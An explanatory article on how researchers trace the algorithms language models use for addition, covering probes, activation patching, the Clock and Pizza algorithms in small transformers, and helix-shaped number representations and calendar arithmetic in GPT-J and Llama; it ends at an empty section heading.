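# Circuit-level evidence of unfamiliar algorithms inside language models

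## What counts as finding an algorithm inside a network

A person who learned column addition at school works out 36 + 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can also produce 95, and can do it in one forward pass, which is one run of the network from the input text to a prediction of the next token (a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol). Engineers chose the network's general design and training procedure, but nobody wrote an addition routine for it. It acquired a way of adding during training, which adjusted many internal numbers until the network predicted text well. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to establish how networks do such computations by examining what happens inside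 them.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, adds two numbers, it makes a rough estimate of the sum and, in parallel, calculates its last digit exactly. The paper reports this instead of two other explanations it considers, that the model memorised an enormous addition table or that it learned the longhand method from text. How firmly researchers can establish such a finding depends on what they can observe inside the network and what they do with those observations.

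Column addition is the baseline for the comparison. It starts at the units digit and passes any carry to the next column. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes this procedure for its own addition test. Usually a carry affects only the next column, but when the two digits in that column add up to nine, the carry continues to the one after it. So 36 + 63 is 99, but adding one to the first number changes every digit of the answer, because 37 + 63 is 100. Working from the right handles this easily, but a language model writes its answer from the left.

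### From the prompt to the answer

Before a language model processes the prompt "36+59=", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Tokenizers differ, but according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the one for Meta's Llama-3 models gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. The prompt therefore becomes four tokens (36, +, 59 and =), and the answer, 95, is a single token. A network with this kind of tokenizer doesn't receive the 3 and the 6 as separate digits that it could line up in columns. It has to learn during training that the token 36 ends in 6, and it has to produce both digits of the answer in one step.

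Nearly all current language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers still build on the account of transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out. Each token becomes a list of numbers, some hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. This list is the beginning of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The arithmetic of the stream is plain:

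stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

Attention heads copy information from one token position to another. A head at the "=" position can copy information about both 36 and 59. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their results independently, so a layer can move different pieces of a calculation at the same time. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a layer of neurons that transforms the information at a single token position. At the position of 36, it might compute that the number is even or in the thirties. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model can combine 36 with 59 only at the position of 59 or later.

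At the end, the network converts the stream at "=" into logits, one score for each token that could come next. If the network has done the sum correctly, 95 gets the highest score. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers, and each forward pass goes through all of them once, whether the sum is easy or hard.

The unfamiliar methods that researchers have traced belong to answers given without written working. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a model as reasoning "in its head" when it reasons during the forward pass rather than out loud in text. The difference is large for arithmetic, because a written carry becomes part of the input to every later forward pass. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a template with one written line per column in an experiment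 on carrying. For the units of 36 + 59, such a line would give 6 + 9 + carry 0 = 15, then the instruction to write 5 and carry 1. Without these lines, the model has to compute the whole sum between reading "=" and producing 95.

### Features and circuits

A forward pass produces thousands of numbers at every layer and token position. Single neurons are poor units for interpreting these numbers because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent some property of the input or output, such as "ends in 6". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the activity both predict the property and causally affect what the model does with it.

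A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced a small one in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with Austin. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to raise the logit for Austin. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this path. Finding an algorithm inside a network means describing what a circuit computes at each step, in terms that someone could follow without knowing which neurons carry it out.

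### Numbers on a circle

Many of the features found in arithmetic are easiest to understand in terms of modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves 1. When the modulus is 10, the remainder is the last digit, so (36 + 59) mod 10 and (6 + 9) mod 10 are both 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) observes that this makes 10 a natural modulus for a network that works with decimal numbers.

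Remainders repeat, and a circle is a convenient way to store something that repeats. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained tiny networks to add modulo 67, and gave one of them a head start by supplying each number as a point on a circle with 67 evenly spaced places. The general recipe sends the number a to the point

(cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T)

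where T is the period, the distance between two numbers that fall on the same point. With T = 10, counting up by one turns the point through 36 degrees. The number 6 sits at 216 degrees, with coordinates of about (−0.81, −0.59). Sixteen is one full turn further on, and 36 is three full turns beyond 6, so 6, 16 and 36 coincide exactly. The number 59 shares its place with 9, at 324 degrees.

Such a sine and cosine pair is called a Fourier feature, after the branch of mathematics that breaks repeating patterns into waves. Representing digits as angles makes them easy to add. For example, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is 180 degrees after a full turn, the position of 5. The Clock algorithm in small trained networks also adds numbers by adding angles.

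A circle of period 10 loses a number's size, so 95 and 5 fall on the same point. A circle of period 100 does separate 36 from 16, but it puts 36 and 37 only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise in the network's activity could make them hard to distinguish. On a circle of period 2, whole numbers fall on two opposite points, one for odd numbers and one for even.

### Patterns, probes and interventions

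Suppose a researcher suspects that a network places numbers on a circle of period 10 and uses the circle to compute the last digit of a sum. Evidence for such a claim comes in three grades.

The weakest evidence is a pattern visible in the network's activity or weights. In the network of Pearce and colleagues, the weights attached to each neuron rise and fall several times as the input number goes from 0 to 66, and these waves emerged as the network began to get unseen sums right. The waves are a good reason to suspect circles, but more evidence is needed, because the same researchers also trained a small network that went from generalising back to memorising and had periodic number representations while it memorised. *Convergent Evolution* adds another reason for caution, since it finds peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the raw frequencies of number tokens, before any network has learned from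 them.

A probe is a small separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from the network's internal activity. A probe for the last digit would sort numbers into ten classes. If it succeeds on numbers held back from its training, the digit can be read from that activity, which a visible wave does not guarantee. *Convergent Evolution* proves that a peak at period T is necessary for a simple (linear) probe to recover the remainder modulo T, but not sufficient, because numbers with different remainders can be so thoroughly interleaved that the probe does little better than guessing. A complicated enough probe may also compute the answer itself from partial information, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, together with a comparison run on random labels.

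Even a flawless probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that the probe and the network are separate models, so the probe's success shows only that the information correlates with the network's internal activity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network adds three numbers using three internal units, labelled A, B and C here.

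| Unit | What it holds | On 1, 2, 3 | On 4, 5, 6 | Weight in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first + second number | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| B | sum of all three | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| C | third number | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A natural hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, as a person might. Probes would support it, because they can read the sum of the first two numbers from unit A and the third number from unit C without error.

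We can test the hypothesis by intervening on the network. We run it on 4, 5, 6 and save the 9 from unit A, then run it on 1, 2, 3 with the saved 9 in place of unit A's 3. If the hypothesis were right, the answer would become 9 + 3 = 12. It stays at 6 because the output gives unit A a weight of zero. This method is called activation patching. It replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another prompt to see whether the answer changes as predicted. Ablation is a blunter method that removes or neutralises a component to see what the network can no longer do. Setting unit A to zero also leaves the answer at 6, whereas setting unit B to zero destroys the answer. The probe was right about what unit A contained, but it could not have shown that unit A was unused.

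The same kind of test works on large models. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Sacramento, as they had predicted. The match with the prediction matters because damage to a network can spoil its answers for many reasons. For the same reason, a drop in accuracy after an ablation needs a control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one that Elazar and colleagues used in 2021. They removed the information that a probe had found, then separately removed the same number of random directions. They concluded that how well a probe reads a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the task.

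Interventions can also mislead. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may still normally use the component, because a second path may have carried the same information. A component can also be necessary for an answer without being sufficient to produce it. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it with activity from another prompt and check whether the behaviour persists. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits that are small, necessary and sufficient are rare, and a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. A claim that a network adds by a particular method therefore nearly always covers only most of what happens on the prompts tested.

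### Unfamiliar compared with what

The simplest comparison is with the column addition taught in school. Its steps are fully explicit, so researchers can check whether a circuit handles the units before the tens, and whether anything in it represents a carry and passes it along.

A method can differ from the one taught in school and still resemble what people do in their heads. To add 36 and 59, many adults would add 60 to 36 and take 1 away, or add 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and then add 80 and 15. In *Circuit Tracing*, which explains the method behind the Claude result, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) invite readers to try this sum mentally and compare. The exercise is worth doing, but it is less reliable as a standard than it looks, because people's reports of their own mental arithmetic may leave out a good deal. Anthropic also notes that even neuroscientists don't know all the details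 of how human brains work.

A method is unfamiliar to mathematics as a whole only if nobody has written it down. This is a stronger standard than being unlike anything people do on paper or in their heads, since a circuit could meet that weaker standard with steps any mathematician would recognise, such as taking remainders or rotating. If a circuit combines familiar steps in a way no textbook describes, people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a new method or an odd use of old ones.

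How researchers search also affects which of these they are likely to find. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts for which humans have no words, and note that most interpretability research concentrates on concepts people readily understand. The tests also favor familiar concepts. To predict that a patched answer will be 12, a researcher must first guess that the network might represent the sum of the first two numbers. If the network used a method unknown to mathematics, researchers would have few such guesses to start from.

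## Addition by rotation in small networks

The clearest case of a network that adds numbers by adding angles is a one-layer toy transformer whose only task is addition modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it and worked out its method from its weights in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Most later work starts from their account, although other researchers have disputed parts of it, mainly how the neurons carry out the steps.

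### The network and its delayed success

The network takes three tokens, a, b and "=", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and predicts the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The numbers are given as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 follows 50. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, and the network has four attention heads and a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

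The network soon got every training pair right, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

The rotation circuit grows gradually, though the change looks sudden from the outside. Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training, and they found three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation circuit grew, with almost no visible effect on unseen pairs. From then until about 14,000 passes, the network lost its memorised answers, and its performance on unseen pairs jumped only in this phase. Weight decay, a part of the training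 procedure that keeps shrinking the network's weights, probably drives the shift, because the rotation circuit needs less weight than a store of memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks didn't grok. Barez and colleagues describe a later account that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. Researchers also used this account to predict "ungrokking", in which a network returns to memorising, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

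### The Clock algorithm step by step

Nanda and colleagues called the learned method Fourier multiplication, and most later papers call it the Clock algorithm. It begins by placing each number on several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k, the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round it, so its period is 113/k. The number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. This network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle for k = 14, counting up by one turns the point through 44.6 degrees, so 50 lands at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees.

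Next, the network combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of theirs. It has only the points' coordinates to work with, a cosine and a sine for each, so it needs the addition formulas from school trigonometry. With x = w_k a and y = w_k b for the two angles, so that x + y = w_k(a+b), they are

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 50 + 80 and k = 14, the first line gives 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53, or about 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. The angles for 50 and 80 are 70.1 and 328.1 degrees, which also add up to 38.2 degrees after subtracting a full turn. The correct answer, 130 − 113 = 17, is at the same angle. The network doesn't take the remainder in a separate step, because adding 113 to a number rotates its point by a whole number of turns.

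The network then compares this point with the position of every candidate answer c, using one more identity:

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)

For each candidate c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers stored in the weights, so this step is only a weighted sum. The result is 1 when c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. The network then adds the results for the five frequencies to get the logit of c. The table shows this sum for three candidates, with all frequencies weighted equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

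| Frequency k | Candidate 17 | Candidate 18 | Candidate 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Candidate 25 shows why one circle isn't enough. On the circle for k = 14, each step is 44.6 degrees, so eight steps fall 3.2 degrees short of a full turn. That puts 25 next to 17 and gives it a score of 0.998, close enough that a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. On the circle for k = 35, the two numbers are almost opposite each other, and over all five frequencies 17's lead over 25 grows from less than 0.002 to 3.6.

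The frequencies a network ends up with seem to depend largely on chance. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler two-layer network and proved that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that happens to start out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights wins.

### The evidence for it

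Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence, one of which is the network's periodic structure. The weights that turn numbers into vectors have noticeable strength at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of those six.

The second concerns the weights that turn neuron activity into logits. Nearly all of this map consists of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the map's size. Along each direction, cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)) explains 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' combined activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines from the last step explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

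The third piece of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and their products, explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activity.

The fourth is ablation. Removing the key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent slightly improved it, lowering the loss (the penalty for giving the right answer less than full probability) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Both losses are tiny, so the improvement matters only as a sign that the other frequencies contributed nothing useful. When Nanda and colleagues instead erased the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

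This is strong evidence about which frequencies the network needs and what form its logits take. It is weaker evidence about how the neurons compute the products in the addition formulas, because a different method that produced the same cosines could pass most of these tests. Other networks show similar structure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products inside an image generator that had learned to draw the picture for a + b from the pictures for a and b.

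### The Pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an unfamiliar algorithm for addition in small transformers. The researchers trained the transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to weight every token equally. Ordinary attention can multiply, because how much a head copies from one token can depend on another token. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two numbers' vectors before the MLP layer. Both kinds of network represented the numbers as points on circles and learned the task perfectly.

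The fixed-attention network takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, and the region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

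In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2))

Its angle is half of what the network needs, and the two ends of each line have to count as the same answer. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. The network's neurons can compute absolute values easily: each is a ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. The two algorithms therefore end with slightly different logits for each frequency:

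Clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is also the method's weakness. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

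Two tests separate the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first number's vector affects a logit in the same way as a small change to the second's. The effects should match in a Pizza network, which uses only the midpoint of the two vectors. The Pizza example scored 99.37 per cent and the Clock example 33.36 per cent. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

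Zhong and colleagues could move networks from Pizza to Clock by gradually raising the strength of attention from fixed to ordinary. The transition was fairly sharp and happened at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for circular representations, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks used for later study.

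### What the neurons compute

Neither of these studies explained how the MLP layer turns its input into the right cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did this for Pizza networks, and their answer is that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron has a phase φ, the angle to which it responds most strongly, and its output weights have almost exactly twice that phase. The phases of the neurons that share a frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the contributions of these neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. With φ running from −π to π, the exact area is

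∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a+b−c))

which is the score that the network needs. In the network they examined most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5 per cent. The pattern is common but not universal. In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in those networks the errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

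They also found that the network compensates for the Pizza algorithm's weakness. Most neurons respond slightly to a second frequency, twice their main one. Numbers that are opposite on the first circle coincide on the second, so this second response helps most where the midpoint falls near the centre. As a result, the logits of this Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit).

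This makes it risky to identify an algorithm from its logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied distance irrelevance to networks that learned addition modulo 31 under several learning rules. Every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, far above 0.6, the cut-off below which a network is classed as Pizza. But a Pizza network with a good enough repair might also score high. Goodness of fit is also a poor guide. In the same paper, the Clock's terms explained 81 per cent of the variance in artificial Pizza logits, and the Pizza's terms explained the same share in artificial Clock logits.

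### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that all these networks follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem gives a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, suppose an answer modulo 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

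The theorem can't split up addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime, but a frequency can still give an approximate clue. On the circle for k = 14, the numbers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 are neighbours, so a neuron with this frequency can indicate that the answer is probably in that group. Neurons with other frequencies indicate other groups, and the correct answer is the number common to all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly higher than the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found roughly this growth in trained networks of several designs. With the modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders. The researchers could not explain why networks that learn their own number vectors need so few frequencies, while some simpler networks learn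 every frequency available.

The template is deliberately loose, so Clock and Pizza could both fit it and still differ in detail. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the details are the same too. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs should form a ring. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints would. The paper concludes that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

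This is compatible with much of the 2023 account, because Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs and ran their ablations on those outputs and on the logits, whereas the disc appears in the neurons' inputs. The disc does cast doubt on the idea that attention has multiplied the sines and cosines before the neurons receive them. The two released networks still differ on Zhong and colleagues' tests, so whether they run "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much variation one allows within an algorithm.

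A more recent experiment also suggests that addition happens before the neurons. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?. Attention looks up the value of each letter and passes the two numbers to the MLP layer, which adds them in the same way whether they began as letters or numerals. To check this, Exoo and colleagues isolated the addition circuit, fed it the sum of the two numbers' vectors for every possible pair, and got the right answer 99.94 per cent of the time. The network learned to add numerals before it learned to look up letters. It was 99.4 per cent accurate on sums it had never seen in any form. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, but it shows a rotation circuit acting as a reusable part of a larger computation.

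### How complete the explanation is

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, uses a much stricter standard of full understanding. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. ARC believes it more or less fully understands networks only up to 32 parameters. It has also tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters, but has not succeeded. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues has more than 220,000 parameters, going by its published dimensions.

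ARC thinks an explanation should let us estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC did this for a ten-parameter network that picks the smaller of two numbers, and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For full understanding, ARC also adds up, in bits, every surprising fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy. The total should be no larger than the amount of optimisation used to choose the weights.

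Parameter counts alone exaggerate the contrast. ARC worked mostly on networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and a big network that repeats one pattern across hundreds of neurons may be easier to explain than a small one with no such pattern. Still, the work of Yip and colleagues suggests that the gap is real. They tried to guarantee the accuracy of their rectangles from the weights alone, without checking every sum. The best guarantees they proved allowed errors of 48 to 70 per cent, while the actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent. They attribute the difference to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel out.

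### Textbook identities in an odd procedure

The Clock algorithm uses well-known mathematics in a less familiar way. Its identities are in school textbooks, and adding hours on a clock is already addition on a circle. A person adding hours moves one hand around one dial, with the numbers in order, and reads off the result. The network uses five dials at once, and adjacent numbers differ by 8 on one dial and by 42 on another. It scores all 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score, rather than constructing an answer as column addition does.

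The absence of carrying is not especially remarkable, since the network is never given digits and 113 has no special connection with the decimal system. The Pizza algorithm is more plausibly unfamiliar. Zhong and colleagues say it had not been described before, and although midpoints and absolute values are elementary, a person would be unlikely to use them to add two numbers.

The circles suit the task because addition modulo 113 wraps around, as a clock does. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so the Clock algorithm that researchers have proposed for large language models is stranger in that respect.

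## Numbers as sets of circles in general-purpose language models

Circles also appear in language models trained on ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found them in GPT-J (an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

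### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the residual stream. They found clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The activity also had a component that rose in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99. They combined the two into a shape they call a generalised helix. An ordinary helix, such as a spring, goes round one circle while moving along a line. The generalised helix goes round four circles while moving along one line:

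helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket contains nine numbers, and C is a table of weights, fitted to the model, that places them in the residual stream. The researchers took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the peaks. They also chose a period of 100, partly because activity was strong there and partly because people count in tens.

The table shows where the helix places 36, 59 and their sum.

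| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Circle of period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| Circle of period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| Circle of period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

In every row, the first two entries add up to the third, ignoring full turns. The line is needed to distinguish 95 from 195 because they have the same position on every circle.

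To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, patched in the state for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. Patching in the full state raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. The fitted helix, which describes the state with only nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, and the circles without the line raised it by 6.83. The main baseline used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the nine directions along which the activity varies most, and these raised the logit by 6.13. The helix's larger effect suggests that it captures what matters for addition and not just what varies. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

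Ordinary addition along a straight line would require the line to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers that looked almost perfect (R² of 0.997), then added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

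### GPT-J from embedding to answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm, in four stages. To add 36 and 59, the model first represents each number as a helix at its own token position. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for 95 at that position. Finally, MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert that helix into logits.

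The evidence for the stages comes from patching individual components. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 83.9 per cent of what all the heads contribute. The outputs of MLP layers 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix of the sum, and they affect the answer mainly through later layers. MLP outputs from layer 19 on affect the logits more directly. The inputs to individual neurons show the same division, with earlier neurons responding mostly to the two separate numbers and later ones to their sum.

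Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, the computation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm, but small networks can reach the same result by the Pizza method, so the right output doesn't show which method a model uses. The helix of the sum also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. The researchers think Llama may use additional methods, perhaps because its MLP layers are gated, which means each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. On a rival account, language models do arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb.

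### Six months after August

Calendar questions are a sharper test, because language models are known to arrange the months on a circle, and rotating around it would be the natural way to add months. To find the month six months after August, a model could start at August's position, 240 degrees, and add half a turn to reach February at 60 degrees. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then maps 14 to February, all in one forward pass.

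Llama's mistakes suggest that it does not answer calendar questions by rotating around a circle, since a rotation would make passing December no harder than passing June. When questions count ahead by at most one cycle (twelve months, for instance), Llama correctly answers 82 per cent of those about months, 92 per cent about weekdays and 97 per cent about the 24-hour clock. When they count up to 24 months ahead, its accuracy on months drops to 65.3 per cent. It answers every question correctly when the answer falls in the same year, but only 55 per cent when the count passes December.

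To find the computation, Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream for small sets of directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap either input separately and get the answer they had predicted. Just after that MLP, the result was present and the inputs were much harder to swap. They could not reliably find a circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

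They then patched results between month questions and plain addition, in both directions. When they put the result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated month question, Llama tended to answer February. Such patches worked about as often as Llama answers these questions correctly without patching, and at least 40 per cent of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. When they put the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, Llama answered 14 or 114. More than 60 per cent of the patches in this direction produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. The patches also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March. This is hard to explain without ordinary addition, because a twelve-month circle puts both numbers at the same point.

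The same patches help locate Llama's errors. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but 63 per cent of patches from such incorrectly answered questions contained the correct sum (here 30). The error often occurs when the model converts the sum to a month.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18's MLP, do most of that layer's addition. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent on plain addition and from 81 to 37 per cent on months (up to twelve ahead). When the researchers kept these 28 and set the rest of the MLP's neurons to zero, accuracy was still 86 per cent on addition and 78 per cent on months. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's combined output points to the sum's position on the circle with that period. The list is probably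 incomplete, because the researchers chose the cut-off by eye. The remaining errors were mostly on large numbers, which suggests that they missed some neurons with long periods.

The circle of period 2 seems to make the answer more precise, even though a circle of period 10 already determines whether a number is even. When the researchers removed only the two neurons of period 2, probability moved from the right month to the neighbouring months.

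The neurons are also a clue to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. For calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one of their two readings mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the amount to add, then multiply the two. The Clock's identities need products of this kind. But in plain addition, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings, so this does not show that Llama uses the identities.

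The most direct test of the circles gave a weaker result. The researchers trained probes on plain addition to find the circles, then used them to set a different sum during a calendar question. Setting the sum to 6 for "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. On average, such changes worked, which is impressive for probes trained without any months, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, the changes had little effect on some prompts, so other activity must carry part of the sum. The results for weekdays were also inconsistent. Patched sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days, and they did not study how it converts 14 to February.

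### Where the circles come from

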